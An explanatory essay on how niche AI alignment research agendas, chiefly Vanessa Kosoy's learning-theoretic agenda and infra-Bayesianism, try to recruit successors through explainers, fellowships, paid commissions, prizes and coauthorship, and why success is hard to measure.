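# Explainers, courses, fellowships and coauthorship as ways to find successors for small AI alignment research agendas

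## What counts as a successor to a research agenda?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make advanced systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of this work happens within research agendas, which are connected sets of problems and methods that their authors believe will help make advanced AI safe. Agendas vary widely in size. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research's annual survey of the field, estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse-engineering neural networks, and that three work on the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. These figures are rough, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

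Kosoy's agenda is niche. Only a handful of people do original work on it, and they gather around a founder, who set out the agenda and still chooses most of its problems. When a founder stops, the work tends to stop too, unless somebody else can continue it. Founders know this and have tried to find or train such people through methods ranging from written explanations to years of joint papers. Whether any of these methods has worked depends on what counts as success.

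Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding more of them to the same programme does little to speed it up. This may be why an agenda can rest on one person for years, since people with enough ideas to lead research usually have their own ideas about where to lead it. Kosoy replied in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that her agenda is different, because it has many "shovel-ready" problems that people can attack in parallel. Both could be right, because having such problems lets newcomers help the founder but doesn't by itself produce anyone who could pose new ones once the founder has gone.

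### The learning-theoretic agenda and singular learning theory

Kosoy told Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that she took a degree in mathematics, made a career in software and began alignment research in her free time. She first described the learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) in 2018. Its goal is a general mathematical theory of agents, which are machines or people that learn detailed models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. With such a theory, researchers could prove that a design is aligned under stated assumptions, much as cryptographers prove a protocol secure, and then check whether the assumptions hold in practice. The starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler hypotheses more weight and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Much of the LTA consists of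 attempts to fix three faults in AIXI: no real machine could run it, its goals can refer only to its own observations, and nothing guarantees that it will do well in any particular world.

The best-known repair is infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel (who writes online as Diffractor). Newcomers often mistake it for the whole agenda. Kosoy explained the problem it addresses to the podcast host Daniel Filan. An ordinary Bayesian agent holds a list of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of the world. If one of them is true, the agent's predictions will converge on what happens. But the real world is more complicated than any description the agent could hold, partly because the world contains the agent. None of the hypotheses is therefore true, a condition learning theorists call nonrealizability, and the guarantee of convergence no longer holds.

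In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For a coin, the set might be every chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.45. The agent judges an action by the worst case in the set. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth at least 0.3 and a bet that pays 1 on tails is worth at least 0.55, so the agent prefers tails. Using sets allows a hypothesis to be partial. For example, the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in an endless string is zero leaves the odd-numbered bits entirely open. An agent can still learn and exploit this pattern, however complicated the odd-numbered bits are. The full theory is much more complex. It also has to track what the agent stood to gain in outcomes that did not happen, since otherwise the agent's later choices can contradict its earlier plan.

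Singular learning theory (SLT) began outside AI safety, as Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning in models such as neural networks. In Filan's *38.2*, a later episode of the same podcast, Jesse Hoogland of the non-profit Timaeus said its central idea is that the geometry of the loss landscape is the key to understanding a network. The loss landscape is the surface formed by plotting a network's error against every possible setting of its weights, and training moves downhill on it. The theory provides a number, the local learning coefficient, that measures how complex the model is at a given point on the surface and that researchers can estimate by experiment. In small language models, Hoogland's team found that the coefficient for one component of the network rose with the number of short word patterns the component had memorised.

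Hoogland credits the mathematician Daniel Murfet with proposing to apply SLT to alignment. So this agenda, too, started with one person's idea, but it now has a research team. Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time people work in the category that includes Timaeus, but that category also covers outsiders who study how networks change during training and may never have used SLT.

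### Five ways of passing an agenda on

An explainer is a text or video that restates existing research so that others can follow it. Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* now has a note that refers beginners to an explainer by Brittany Gelb instead of the original posts, whose notation is obsolete.

Prizes pay outsiders for a result or a good explanation. ALTER, a non-profit where Kosoy directs AI research, announced a prize to encourage work on the LTA.

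Textbooks and lecture courses take a student through the material in order. Kosoy published the *Learning Theoretic Agenda Reading List* after more and more people asked her for one. She then released video lectures in October 2024, which she lists on her forum profile.

In a mentored stream, a few fellows in a training programme work under one mentor on that mentor's agenda. The fellowship MATS has offered such a stream with Kosoy. According to MATS's *Agent Foundations* page, fellows get a weekly hour-long group meeting, a shared chat workspace and detailed comments on drafts. PIBBSS, another fellowship, recruits researchers from other sciences.

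Long coauthorship is closer to an apprenticeship. According to Appel, Kosoy came up with almost all of the ideas and theorems in the first infra-Bayesian posts, and Appel fleshed out the proof sketches and typed everything up.

### From reader to successor

People who encounter an agenda through any of these routes can reach different stages, listed below from least to most independent. Some people skip stages, as when a strong mathematician proves a theorem without ever having explained the agenda to anyone.

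| Stage | What the person does | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Follows the existing work | Solves exercises, or finds an error |
| Explainer | Restates the work for others | Publishes an explainer that the founder recommends |
| Contributor | Works on problems the founder set | Publishes an original result on one of them |
| Independent researcher | Chooses problems without the founder's direction | Publishes an original result on a self-chosen problem, in a paper without the founder; a trainee or grant of one's own makes the case stronger |
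| Successor | Does independent research on the agenda in question, and is still doing it | Passes the tests for independence with recent work on that agenda |

"Independent" here describes a researcher who chooses their own problems. Petillo introduces Kosoy as an independent researcher in another common sense, someone who lives on grants. A researcher who lives on grants can still work only on someone else's questions.

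Of these tests, whether someone chooses their own problem is probably the most informative. Now that AI systems also prove theorems, an original theorem is weaker evidence about the person who publishes it. The founders of Resolution, a large non-profit that Murfet, Hoogland and other Timaeus researchers joined in 2026, made a related point after AI had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. They wrote that research still takes judgment about which theorems are worth proving, and that people acquire this judgment through long experience and intensive mentorship. It is tacit knowledge, which practitioners use without having written it down.

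Outsiders can't easily see who chose a research problem, so funders look at who signed the paper. The European Commission's *ERC Starting Grants* programme for 2026 pays researchers up to €1.5 million over five years to start or consolidate their own team. Applicants must already have shown potential for independence, for example through an important publication as main author or a publication without their PhD supervisor. The sociologists of science van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019), in *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, called the supervisor test easy to game because a supervisor who knows the rule can stay off a paper. In applicants' CVs, they found papers without the supervisor, some of which had a co-supervisor as coauthor.

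Their own proposal has two parts, and neither works well for a niche agenda. The first measures how central the former supervisor is in the researcher's network of coauthors, and whether the supervisor's contacts form a separate clique. They acknowledge that this measure fails when everyone belongs to a single clique, which is roughly the case in a field with three full-time people. The second measures whether the researcher now publishes outside the areas where the supervisor works. This is sensible for a university that wants new lines of research, but backwards for finding a successor to an agenda, because a researcher who stayed and took over would score as dependent, while one who left would score as independent.

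Van den Besselaar and Sandström use a more useful definition from the US National Academies. An independent investigator is free to define the problem and choose how to approach it, whether alone, as head of a group or as a member of a consortium. Someone can meet this definition while staying on a founder's agenda. They also cite research in which evaluators more often judged women dependent on their supervisors and men independent, even when the men had followed their supervisors' lines of work. That is a good reason to decide what counts as a successor before looking at the candidates' names.

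Winning a grant of one's own is a useful but imperfect sign that a researcher counts as a successor. The ERC scheme requires a PhD defended at least two years before the start of 2026. Kosoy, who founded the agenda, describes herself as a PhD student at the Technion in Israel whose doctoral research is the same as her agenda, so she could not have applied.

Arb Research's list of the LTA's 2025 output includes a paper by Kosoy alone, another by Appel and Kosoy, an introductory explainer by Gelb on why ordinary Bayesianism falls short, and a piece by Marcus Ogren on a variant of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an existing part of the agenda. Appel's paper has Kosoy, the agenda's founder, as a coauthor. Ogren's piece doesn't, so it passes the supervisor test, but the byline doesn't show who picked the problem or how much Kosoy helped with it.

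### Same trainee, opposite verdicts

Suppose a topologist called Ines spends a summer in a mentored stream on the LTA. She proves and publishes a theorem that answers one of the founder's questions. Two years later, she runs a small team at an AI company, testing language models for deception. She picks the team's problems and supervises two junior researchers, but she hasn't opened a paper on infra-Bayesianism since she started the job.

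In the fellowship's alumni survey, Ines reports that she works full-time in AI safety. The fellowship can fairly count this as a success because it exists to bring people into the field. She was a contributor and became an independent researcher, but she is not a successor, so the founder crosses her off the list of people who could take over the agenda.

The survey can also miss a successor. If Ines had taken a university post in probability theory and kept extending infra-Bayesianism there, she might have told the survey that she had left AI safety, even though the founder would have had a successor. And an agenda can have no successors even when the figure for alumni "still in the field" is high.

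### Why a successor is weak evidence for the teaching

Even confirming that someone is a successor doesn't show that the mentoring or the textbook made them one. For Kosoy's stream, MATS describes ideal candidates as people with experience of "proving difficult original theorems", turning a vague idea into rigorous mathematics and finding the relevant literature on their own. They should also know functional analysis and general topology, and applicants have to answer a set of mathematical problems. Someone who meets these criteria is already doing original research. If they publish on the LTA a year later, the mentoring may have been decisive, or it may only have given them a topic.

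This is the selection problem. A mentor who has an hour a week for the whole group has good reason not to choose fellows at random, but this makes the stream's effect hard to measure. Suppose a stream takes four fellows and one becomes a successor. The success rate is 25 percent even if that fellow would have found the agenda anyway, in which case the stream had no effect. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help, but it takes many more people than one small stream admits.

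Some people don't need a fellowship stream to get started. Kosoy told Petillo that she came across papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Hutter by chance, started developing her own ideas and posted them on the forum LessWrong. She was then invited to workshops, and eventually MIRI offered to pay her. If a fellowship had admitted her in her first year, it would now be citing her as proof that fellowships work, even though she didn't need one.

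Selection affects the other routes too. Appel warned readers of the infra-Bayesian posts that they would have to load "a tower of novel concepts" into their heads, so anyone who learned them all had already shown talent and persistence. And founders presumably keep writing papers with the junior colleagues who turn out to be good.

Comparisons between agendas have a different weakness, because agendas differ in more than their teaching. Resolution aims to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, with SLT as one of several lines of work. If SLT has plenty of researchers in 2028, better lectures won't be the obvious explanation. SLT also lets newcomers run experiments on real neural networks, some with billions of parameters. The LTA mostly offers theorems, and Kosoy has kept deep learning out of its focus because nobody yet has a good mathematical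 account of why it works. A student might well choose SLT without having read either agenda's teaching material.

Money alone doesn't explain the LTA's size, though. Arb Research names four funders but gives no amounts. The funders include the British research agency ARIA and Coefficient Giving, one of the larger funders of AI safety work.

An agenda can also grow without anyone being taught it. Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers and does not currently plan to recruit or develop people who still need substantial mentorship. Its founders concede that this may reduce opportunities for that group. If Resolution hires an established mathematician who then takes up SLT and starts choosing problems in it, SLT will have gained a successor who did not come through a fellowship or course.

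## Do written explainers turn readers into researchers?

Explaining an agenda in writing takes less of a founder's time than mentoring, and one good text can serve every newcomer who finds it. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) is a well-known argument for this kind of work. New researchers have to learn many earlier results before they can add their own, and most people treat that effort as a rite of passage. Olah and Carter thought better explanations could make it far easier. They called the missing work of digesting and explaining ideas "research debt", after the technical debt programmers run up when they write code fast and put off tidying it.

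Part of their argument is that an author explains a piece of work once, but every reader has to work to understand it. In a group of N researchers who all need to follow one another, each person's effort grows roughly as a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining one's own work and b is the effort of understanding one colleague's. Putting more effort into explaining lowers b, which saves more in a bigger group. If authors put in too little, keeping up with everyone eventually becomes too much work and people retreat into narrower specialties.

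A niche agenda gains little, at its current size, from the reading time an explainer saves. If an explainer takes 300 hours to write and saves each serious reader 20 hours, it needs fifteen such readers to make up the writing time, and the LTA has about three full-time researchers. So the explainer is worth writing mainly if it brings in people who would otherwise have given up. People on alignment forums, who call this work "distillation", expect it to do that. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page, a good intellectual pipeline makes it easier for newcomers to learn existing ideas and then discover more.

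Olah and Carter also thought explaining was hard to delegate. A good explanation often changes the idea it explains, and producing one can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so they ruled out giving the job to less skilled people. They also doubted that one person writing a textbook could polish every idea from scratch. This is a problem for a small agenda, because the few people who understand it well enough to explain it have the least time to spare from research.

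The people behind the online journal Distill thought that plenty of people wanted to do this work but had no career path, no training and few role models. The journal was partly an attempt to change that. It relied on volunteers, and in July 2021 its editors announced a one-year break. They wrote in *Distill Hiatus* (2021) that the friction of running a journal had made the team struggle with burnout.

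### Wentworth's call for specialists

The alignment researcher John Wentworth took up the idea in *Call For Distillers* (2022). After working out the rough mathematics of a recent result, he had spent about two months explaining it for publication, and he still wasn't happy with the explanation. He suggested that specialists could take over some of this work. An "independent" distiller would choose published research and explain it alone. An "adjunct" distiller would work directly with a researcher or small team, regularly writing up what they were thinking and why.

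The skills Wentworth lists are demanding. A distiller has to invent intuitive examples while reading a mathematical argument, extract its central story, and write or draw clearly. Distillers should also do most of the work of closing the gap between researcher and reader, so that neither has to spend much effort on it. An adjunct needs to write quickly without being a perfectionist. Somebody who can do all this with the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism is probably close to being able to prove things in it.

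Wentworth's example of an adjunct was Mark Xu, who had written up ideas of the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth believed that Xu did this to move into technical research later, and he expected many others to do the same. If so, writing explainers can help the writer become a researcher, whether or not it does the same for readers.

A later commenter on the post said that a wave of distillation projects had followed, some of them great, but so many mediocre that the commenter now flinched at the word "distillation" in a title. People often write an explainer while they are still trying to understand a subject, which is reasonable for them but fills the forum with beginners' work. Wentworth had asked for distillers, and the community responded with contests and with training exercises at SERI MATS (now MATS). The commenter pointed out that these don't automatically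 produce anyone dedicated to explaining.

Other commenters doubted that explaining is separate from research. One argued that original researchers also read something, get confused and work their way out of the confusion, and that someone preparing a lesson may discover that the original work is wrong, which is a research result. Another thought the distinction came from treating alignment as a hard science that advances by proving theorems. Much of the field is an ongoing argument across blogs, papers and talks, with replies and retractions, so it is hard to say where explaining stops and contributing begins.

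This objection should have less force for infra-Bayesianism, which does have theorems. Even there, a better explanation can also be a discovery about the theory, as happened with the "Nirvana trick". Diffractor and Vanessa used this trick in their 2020 posts to handle decision problems with a predictor who acts on a forecast of what the agent will do. It assigns the agent a huge reward whenever its action contradicts the forecast. The theory always assumes the worst case for the agent, so it never selects a case where the forecast is wrong. Appel wrote in a later review that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that followed directly once the mathematics was elegant enough.

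### Ten attempts to explain infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a good test of explainers because many people wanted to understand it and failed. One reviewer called the founding sequence their favourite work of its kind from 2020, "and I say this without actually understanding it". Abram Demski reported in *Job Offering* (2022) that several people had "bounced off" the existing posts, and was tempted to call this nearly universal. Demski had carefully worked through the first three posts and reviewed the notes more than once, but still couldn't confidently apply the ideas.

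Some readers did better with a podcast than with text. Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy to provide context for the sequence, not to replace it. One commenter on Demski's post recalled the episode as the first thing on the subject they hadn't given up on, and a newsletter writer said it finally made the sequence clear enough to summarise.

The table below covers ten written or recorded attempts by people other than the founders. The dates and most of the last column come from LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* topic page. The fourth column relies on public statements. "Not stated" means the listing doesn't mention mentoring, so the author may well have had a mentor. The page also omits authors' names on joint posts, so the table may miss some later work.

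| Author | Date | Form | Tie to a mentor or founder at the time | Later original work on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Shimi | January 2021 | Guide to the founding posts | Kosoy and Appel answered questions and gave feedback | None listed |
| Viktoria Malyasova | April 2022 | Post on a classical theorem about Bayesian learning | Not stated | Post on "mortal population games", March 2023 |
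| Jan Kirchner | May 2022 | Illustrated post on updating beliefs | Not stated | None listed |
| Thomas Larsen | May 2022 | Gentle introduction with small examples | Not stated | None listed under Larsen's name |
| Jack Parker and Connall Garrod | September 2022 | Exercises and beginners' videos | Wrote the exercises with Appel | None listed under their names |
| Martín Soto | November 2022 | Short account of PreDCA, Kosoy's alignment proposal | Not stated | None listed |
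| David Matolcsi | February to April 2023 | Critical review, technical companion and non-technical explanation | Fellow at SERI MATS | A criticism of one of the theory's consequences, April 2023 |
| Lorxus (pseudonym) | August 2023 | 28-page mathematical introduction | None apparent; the post invited job offers | Entry for the ALTER prize, September 2023 |
| CarolusRenniusVitellius (pseudonym) | September 2023 | Near high-school level, with exercises | Not stated | None listed |
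| Brittany Gelb | May to December 2025 | Five-part course with separate proofs | MIRI commissioned it; Gelb continued in Kosoy's research group, CORAL | Part five treats decision problems; how much is new is unclear |

These texts differ a lot in ambition. Kirchner left out most of the measure theory and used pictures to work through one update, about looking for a phone in the dark. One reader came away more confused, and Kirchner conceded that the post had been too loose. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2023) posted *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* "80%-baked" while still writing the answers to the exercises. At the ambitious end, Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022) wanted *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* to get readers to the point of developing their own proofs.

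That was the most direct attempt to turn readers into contributors. Appel had earlier argued that working through problems teaches the theory better than reading the old posts, and had described the exercises as enough to reinvent a good chunk of it. Appel had also struggled to get useful feedback, because it required somebody to work through the whole set and few people had. Parker's page on the Alignment Forum lists only the first part.

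An explainer's popularity is little evidence of whether it turns readers into researchers, because readers can be grateful for it without opening the work it explains. On the topic page, the video series has 140 points from readers, the founding introduction has 111, and *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, the founders' first technical post, has 41.

### What Gelb's sequence does differently

The founders now recommend Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* over their own 2020 posts, which they concede weren't optimised for teaching. So five years after the theory appeared, it has an explainer that meets the test for the second stage on the path from reader to successor.

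Gelb changed the order of the material. The 2020 introduction moves within a single post from the problem of nonrealizability to "sa-measures", which the theory uses in place of probability distributions. Sa-measures can include negative quantities, and they carry the extra record of unrealised outcomes that the full theory needs. Readers have to accept them before seeing a simple use of the theory.

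In part one, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) starts with the failure that the theory should repair. An agent assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and estimates it with Laplace's rule. After h heads in n flips, the rule gives the next flip a chance of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of being heads. Suppose the flips actually come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips the agent has seen five heads, so it puts the chance of another head at 6/9, or two thirds. The next eight flips are all tails. By the end of that block the agent considers tails more likely, but the next sixteen flips are heads. Although the pattern is simple, the agent never settles on a good approximation, because none of its hypotheses allows for blocks.

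The second example shows why sets of distributions help. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, faces two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. Bob can decline to bet, or he can answer and win $1.10 if he is right or lose $1 if he is wrong. He assumes that his answer doesn't affect the truth, so he sees a 50 percent chance of winning, expects to gain 5 cents, and bets. But Omega can foresee both Bob's answers and the correct ones. Bob has only a one in four chance of being right on both questions, and in every other case Omega can ask one he will get wrong. His actual expected loss is 47.5 cents per round (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475).

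Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, keeps a set of all the accounts of how Omega chooses questions and judges each option by its worst case. Whatever answers she plans to give, at least one account in the set makes her lose on average. Refusing to bet is worth zero under all of them, so she refuses.

Part two covers standard reinforcement learning theory, without any infra-Bayesianism. Its topics include regret (how much worse an agent does than if it had known its environment from the start) and traps (mistakes the agent can't undo). Part three rebuilds the same concepts with credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. A set is convex if it includes every weighted mixture of its members. Gelb uses credal sets to put off the extra bookkeeping that the founders introduced in their first post.

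The fourth part connects the theory to the Markov decision process, which machine learning researchers already use and in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Gelb replaces each transition probability with a credal set, then gives an algorithm for finding an optimal policy over a limited number of steps. The more general objects appear only in part five, together with the puzzles about predictors that opened the 2020 sequence.

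The proofs are in separate posts, so a reader can follow the main argument first. In the *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* (2025), Gelb expands a proof from the founding sequence. Readers who want to do research still need parts of the older posts, because the founders note that some of the results there appear nowhere else.

Part one quickly drew the sort of reader an agenda needs. A commenter questioned whether an agent must be able to simulate its environment to learn about it. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about a rule that assigns numbers to networks of points. Under one, the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and under the other, the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Computing either number is infeasible for large networks in general. But an agent that can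 choose its own test case needs only a fully connected network of n points to tell them apart, since the first rule gives n and the second gives 1. The reply accepted the point but called it mostly immaterial, because such cases are contrived and any set of hypotheses that people could specify and an agent could learn would still leave out the real universe. The commenter had understood the argument well enough to test it, which most readers of the 2020 posts had not. By part four, the topic page shows no comments.

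### Did the explainers bring anyone in?

If explainers recruit researchers, we should see outsiders read one and later publish original work on the agenda. Lorxus is the clearest candidate in the table. The August 2023 introduction invited readers to send feedback or job offers, which suggests Lorxus was looking for a way in, and within two months Lorxus entered ALTER's prize for work on the LTA. Malyasova also published an explanation first, then a technical post eleven months later. The listing doesn't show what happened in between, so a mentor could have mattered more than the writing.

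However, the table lists people who wrote explainers, and most of those an explainer might recruit would only have read one. A better check is to start from the original work and look at how the people who wrote it got involved. Besides the founders, people with original posts on the topic page include Marcus Ogren, Hanna Gabor and a researcher who posts as Yegreg. None of the three has an earlier explainer there under their own name. Yegreg's first listed post came out of a SERI MATS research sprint. Ogren is married to Kosoy, and Kosoy's *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* (2024) mentions that Ogren edited the recordings. All three may have read Shimi or Larsen, but Yegreg and Ogren also had more direct contact with the research than a forum post provides.

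Explainers visibly produced readers, and then more explainers. Larsen drew on Shimi's guide, and a reader of Larsen's post who had found the mathematics a barrier wrote that the central objects now felt intuitive. Lorxus called the 2023 text a "redistillation". One of its readers, who knew no measure theory and little topology, had repeatedly failed to get through presentations of the theory and asked whether there was any alternative to learning both fields first. A better explainer can give such a reader the motivation and the main idea, but the reader would still need years of mathematics to prove a theorem.

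Readers who already know the mathematics may still lack a reason to learn the theory. One commenter on Demski's post had a background in mathematics and had once been excited about rigorous alignment work, but had also given up on the write-ups. The commenter said that without already knowing what the theory was about, it wasn't clear that learning it was worth the time, and suggested that pay might persuade people who were undecided. The first part of Gelb's sequence opens with why anyone should care, so it seems well suited to a reader like this. But Gelb finished the sequence only in December 2025, and a mathematician who started then has had little time to learn the theory and publish something, so it's too early to conclude much from the lack of an obvious recruit.

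### Explaining as practice for the writer

The table can also be read as showing that an explainer is mostly an exercise for its author, who has often joined the field already. Two writers give good testimony for the first half of this reading. Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, recalled writing an article for Distill that required rereading a standard textbook, spending long sessions at a whiteboard and starting over a couple of times. Greydanus found the process frustrating but said it makes you a better researcher. It also involved working with Olah and other editors with high standards, so part of the benefit may have come from mentoring. One of Wentworth's commenters began in alignment by spending a few months on unoriginal teaching material, and suspected that writing some later pieces had taught the commenter more than anyone would learn from reading them.

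The second half holds for some of the authors. Parker and Garrod were working with Appel, Matolcsi was a fellow, and Gelb had a commission. The founders helped Shimi by answering questions about a draft, but that is much less than mentoring. Similarly, in singular learning theory, Liam Carroll had written a master's thesis under Daniel Murfet before he produced a well-known introduction to the subject. Lorxus doesn't fit the pattern, and for half of the entries in the table, the listing doesn't have enough information to tell.

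Fewer of these authors went on to do research on the agenda than we would expect if writing explainers were practice for it. Larsen went on to explain other things, including a theory of very wide neural networks and, with Eli Lifland, what the various alignment organisations were working on. Kirchner finished the 2022 post unsure what the theory meant for AI safety. Matolcsi studied it in far more depth and wrote a mostly critical review, but also won a contest for explaining it. Having decided that the agenda had serious problems, Matolcsi still engaged with it substantively, later criticising the monotonicity principle, a constraint on what an infra-Bayesian agent can value.

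For these authors, writing an explainer looks more like a trial period. They had to understand the theory well enough to judge it, and some then decided to work on something else. When that happens, the founder gets no successor, but the author avoids spending years on an agenda they don't believe in, and a careful critic can be useful to the people who stay.

Gelb comes closest to having moved from explaining research to doing it. The fifth part of the sequence formalises several puzzles about predictors for an agent that faces them repeatedly. It ends with a theorem on when the agent's best policy in the formal model is also best in the original puzzle, with the proofs in a companion piece. If these results are Gelb's own, Gelb has become a contributor. Kosoy commented on the work and supplied some of the mathematical examples in part one, so it isn't clear who chose the problem. Gelb also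 had a commission from MIRI and then a place in Kosoy's group, support that most of the other authors in the table apparently lacked.

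## Have prizes and paid explanation jobs brought in successors?

MIRI's commission for Gelb followed several other attempts to pay people to explain or extend infra-Bayesianism. These were a job advert, a $50,000 research prize and a small writing contest, all between March 2022 and September 2023. Such offers can produce a text without bringing in anyone new, or bring in someone who leaves when the money runs out.

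### Wentworth's contest

A year after his call for distillers, Wentworth offered $500 in *$500 Bounty/Contest* (2023) for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. He suspected that its founders had rederived a lot of game theory in needlessly abstract terms. Readers pledged another $980, bringing the total to $1,480.

Wentworth proposed that an infra-Bayesian agent acts like a player in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. For the earlier coin, whose chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.45, an imaginary adversary would choose 0.3 if the agent bet on heads and 0.45 if it bet on tails. The game also explains why the theory uses convex sets. An adversary who can choose either 0.3 or 0.45 can also toss a fair coin to decide between them, which amounts to choosing 0.375. In the same way, every mixture of permitted options is also permitted.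 A commenter recalled Kosoy saying in person that this view basically works and that she had a result somewhere about the equivalence.

Entrants had about five weeks, until the end of April, and Wentworth would divide the money according to his own "highly-subjective judgement". He entered a three-paragraph sample as a baseline and would pay nobody if no entry improved on it. He conceded that $500 probably wouldn't cover the effort of doing the job well.

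No entry did exactly what Wentworth had asked. He gave 75 percent of the pool, or $1,110, to David Matolcsi for *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, and left $370 unpaid. It describes a game in which an agent plays against a malevolent deity called Murphy, who knows the agent's whole policy but has to obey some law that the agent must learn from experience. Wentworth considered this the best conceptual explanation he had seen, but it used no mathematics, so it didn't connect the game to the theory's definitions as he had wanted.

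Matolcsi already knew the theory before the contest. Matolcsi had a background in pure mathematics, applied to Kosoy's stream at SERI MATS and spent three and a half months there. The mostly critical review came out of that fellowship and was published on 28 February 2023, almost a month before Wentworth announced the contest and two months before the winning post. The winning post is mostly an abridged version of a longer technical piece that Matolcsi published on the same day as the review.

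This helps explain how so little money could buy anything useful. If a junior researcher costs $6,000 a month (an assumed figure), $1,110 pays for about four working days. One forum user, who had decided against applying for a job connected with the theory, suggested a retainer of about £2,000 a month just to work through it and look for illuminating examples. The prize would have covered less than half a month of this retainer. Four days may be enough to shorten a post you have already written, but an outsider would first have to learn the theory. At the assumed rate, Matolcsi's fellowship took $21,000 worth of time, about 19 times the prize, all before the contest existed.

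Wentworth had asked only for a text, and he got one for little money. Kosoy had already mentored the winner, who had already decided to look into other approaches first.

### Paying for time

Newcomers may not be able to spend months learning a theory on the chance of a prize, and a salary removes that obstacle. In March 2022, Abram Demski advertised a job helping to communicate infra-Bayesianism. The work would probably include explaining the theory again from the ground up, helping with a textbook and exercises, and editing further posts. Demski wanted a good editor with good judgement about mathematical exposition. A background in reinforcement learning theory was a bonus.

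The next day, Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared the advert outside the alignment forums, on a chat server for category theorists. Rogers explained that AI safety had a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people could follow. Under Demski's post, a postdoc whose contract was due to end that August wrote that it could be the perfect job.

Demski later marked the post closed without naming a hire. Larsen's introduction, which came out two months after the advert, linked to it. By September 2022, Parker and Garrod had made their videos for beginners and written exercises with Appel, which is close to the work Demski had described. One of these people may have got the job, but nothing public confirms it. If one did, the job produced texts but no successor, since LessWrong's topic page lists no later original work on the agenda by any of them.

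Some readers of the advert thought a bounty would be better. One cited the contest for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows), which seemed to have worked reasonably well. Another replied that bounties suit a variety of small contributions. This commenter wouldn't take on a long, difficult project for the chance of a prize, especially one judged subjectively, and suggested paying for tasks of a couple of weeks and then offering jobs to the people who did them well. That would have let both sides try working together before making a larger commitment. Wentworth's contest a year later was about the right size for the initial task, but it didn't lead to a job offer.

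MIRI's commission for Gelb is the strongest example in favor of paying people to explain research. It produced the text that Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy now recommend and, unlike the contest, it was followed by the explainer joining Kosoy's research group. But MIRI may have picked Gelb because Gelb already looked like a researcher, in which case the commission did less to bring Gelb in.

### The ALTER prize

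ALTER designed its prize to find people, whereas Wentworth had wanted an explanation. In September 2022 Kosoy announced $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the LTA submitted before 1 October 2023. ALTER would consider any winner for a research position, and Kosoy called such hires her "foremost reason" for organising the prize. ALTER promised contestants no mentoring, which Kosoy considered an advantage because the prize would pick out researchers who could work with minimal guidance. Contestants could still ask her and Appel technical questions on a chat server, and she expected to comment on well-written research proposals.

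An entry had to contain a new theorem that was hard to prove, or an unexpected new definition with many natural properties. It also had to address one of eight topics, which included infra-Bayesian logic and learning in environments where some mistakes are irreversible. Kosoy's examples of results that would have qualified included a definition from her work on infra-Bayesian physicalism and another from the founders' first technical post, so she was in effect asking newcomers to match what she and Appel had done.

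Kosoy would choose three finalists. According to the version of the announcement on the EA Forum, which ALTER posted, the judges were Kosoy, Appel, Shimi and Filan. Each would give a score from 0 to 4, and ALTER would pay only if the best entry's total reached 12 out of 16.

The rules barred the judges, their close relatives and partners, and anyone ALTER employed or supported. Such rules are normal for a prize, but in an agenda this small they excluded many of the people who could have won. In early 2023, Matolcsi reported that Kosoy thought only three people in the world fully understood the infra-Bayesian sequence. Kosoy and Appel were presumably two of them.

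ALTER received one entry, judged it insufficient and didn't award the prize. The entry was almost certainly from Lorxus, who posted a submission on 30 September 2023, the last day.

Lorxus, a mathematician, also seems to be the only outsider these offers reached. Lorxus posted *Untangling Infrabayesianism* three months after Wentworth's contest closed, too late to win anything, and described it as a first draft that might have served as a minimum entry. The contest may have prompted the explainer.

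Neither offer kept Lorxus on the agenda. By May 2024 Lorxus was working on voting theory, trying to repair a proof about methods that choose winners partly by lottery. Lorxus has also mentioned some fairly bad experiences seeking grants or a research position, but did not say who was involved.

The fast track to a job applied only to winners, so the prize offered nothing to a promising entrant who didn't win. This is defensible, since the judges had read the entry and a founder with little time can't train everyone who is keen. ALTER could also hire people by other routes, and may have been in touch with Lorxus privately. Still, the search had turned up one candidate in more than a year, and paying that candidate for a month to revise the work might have been worth trying.

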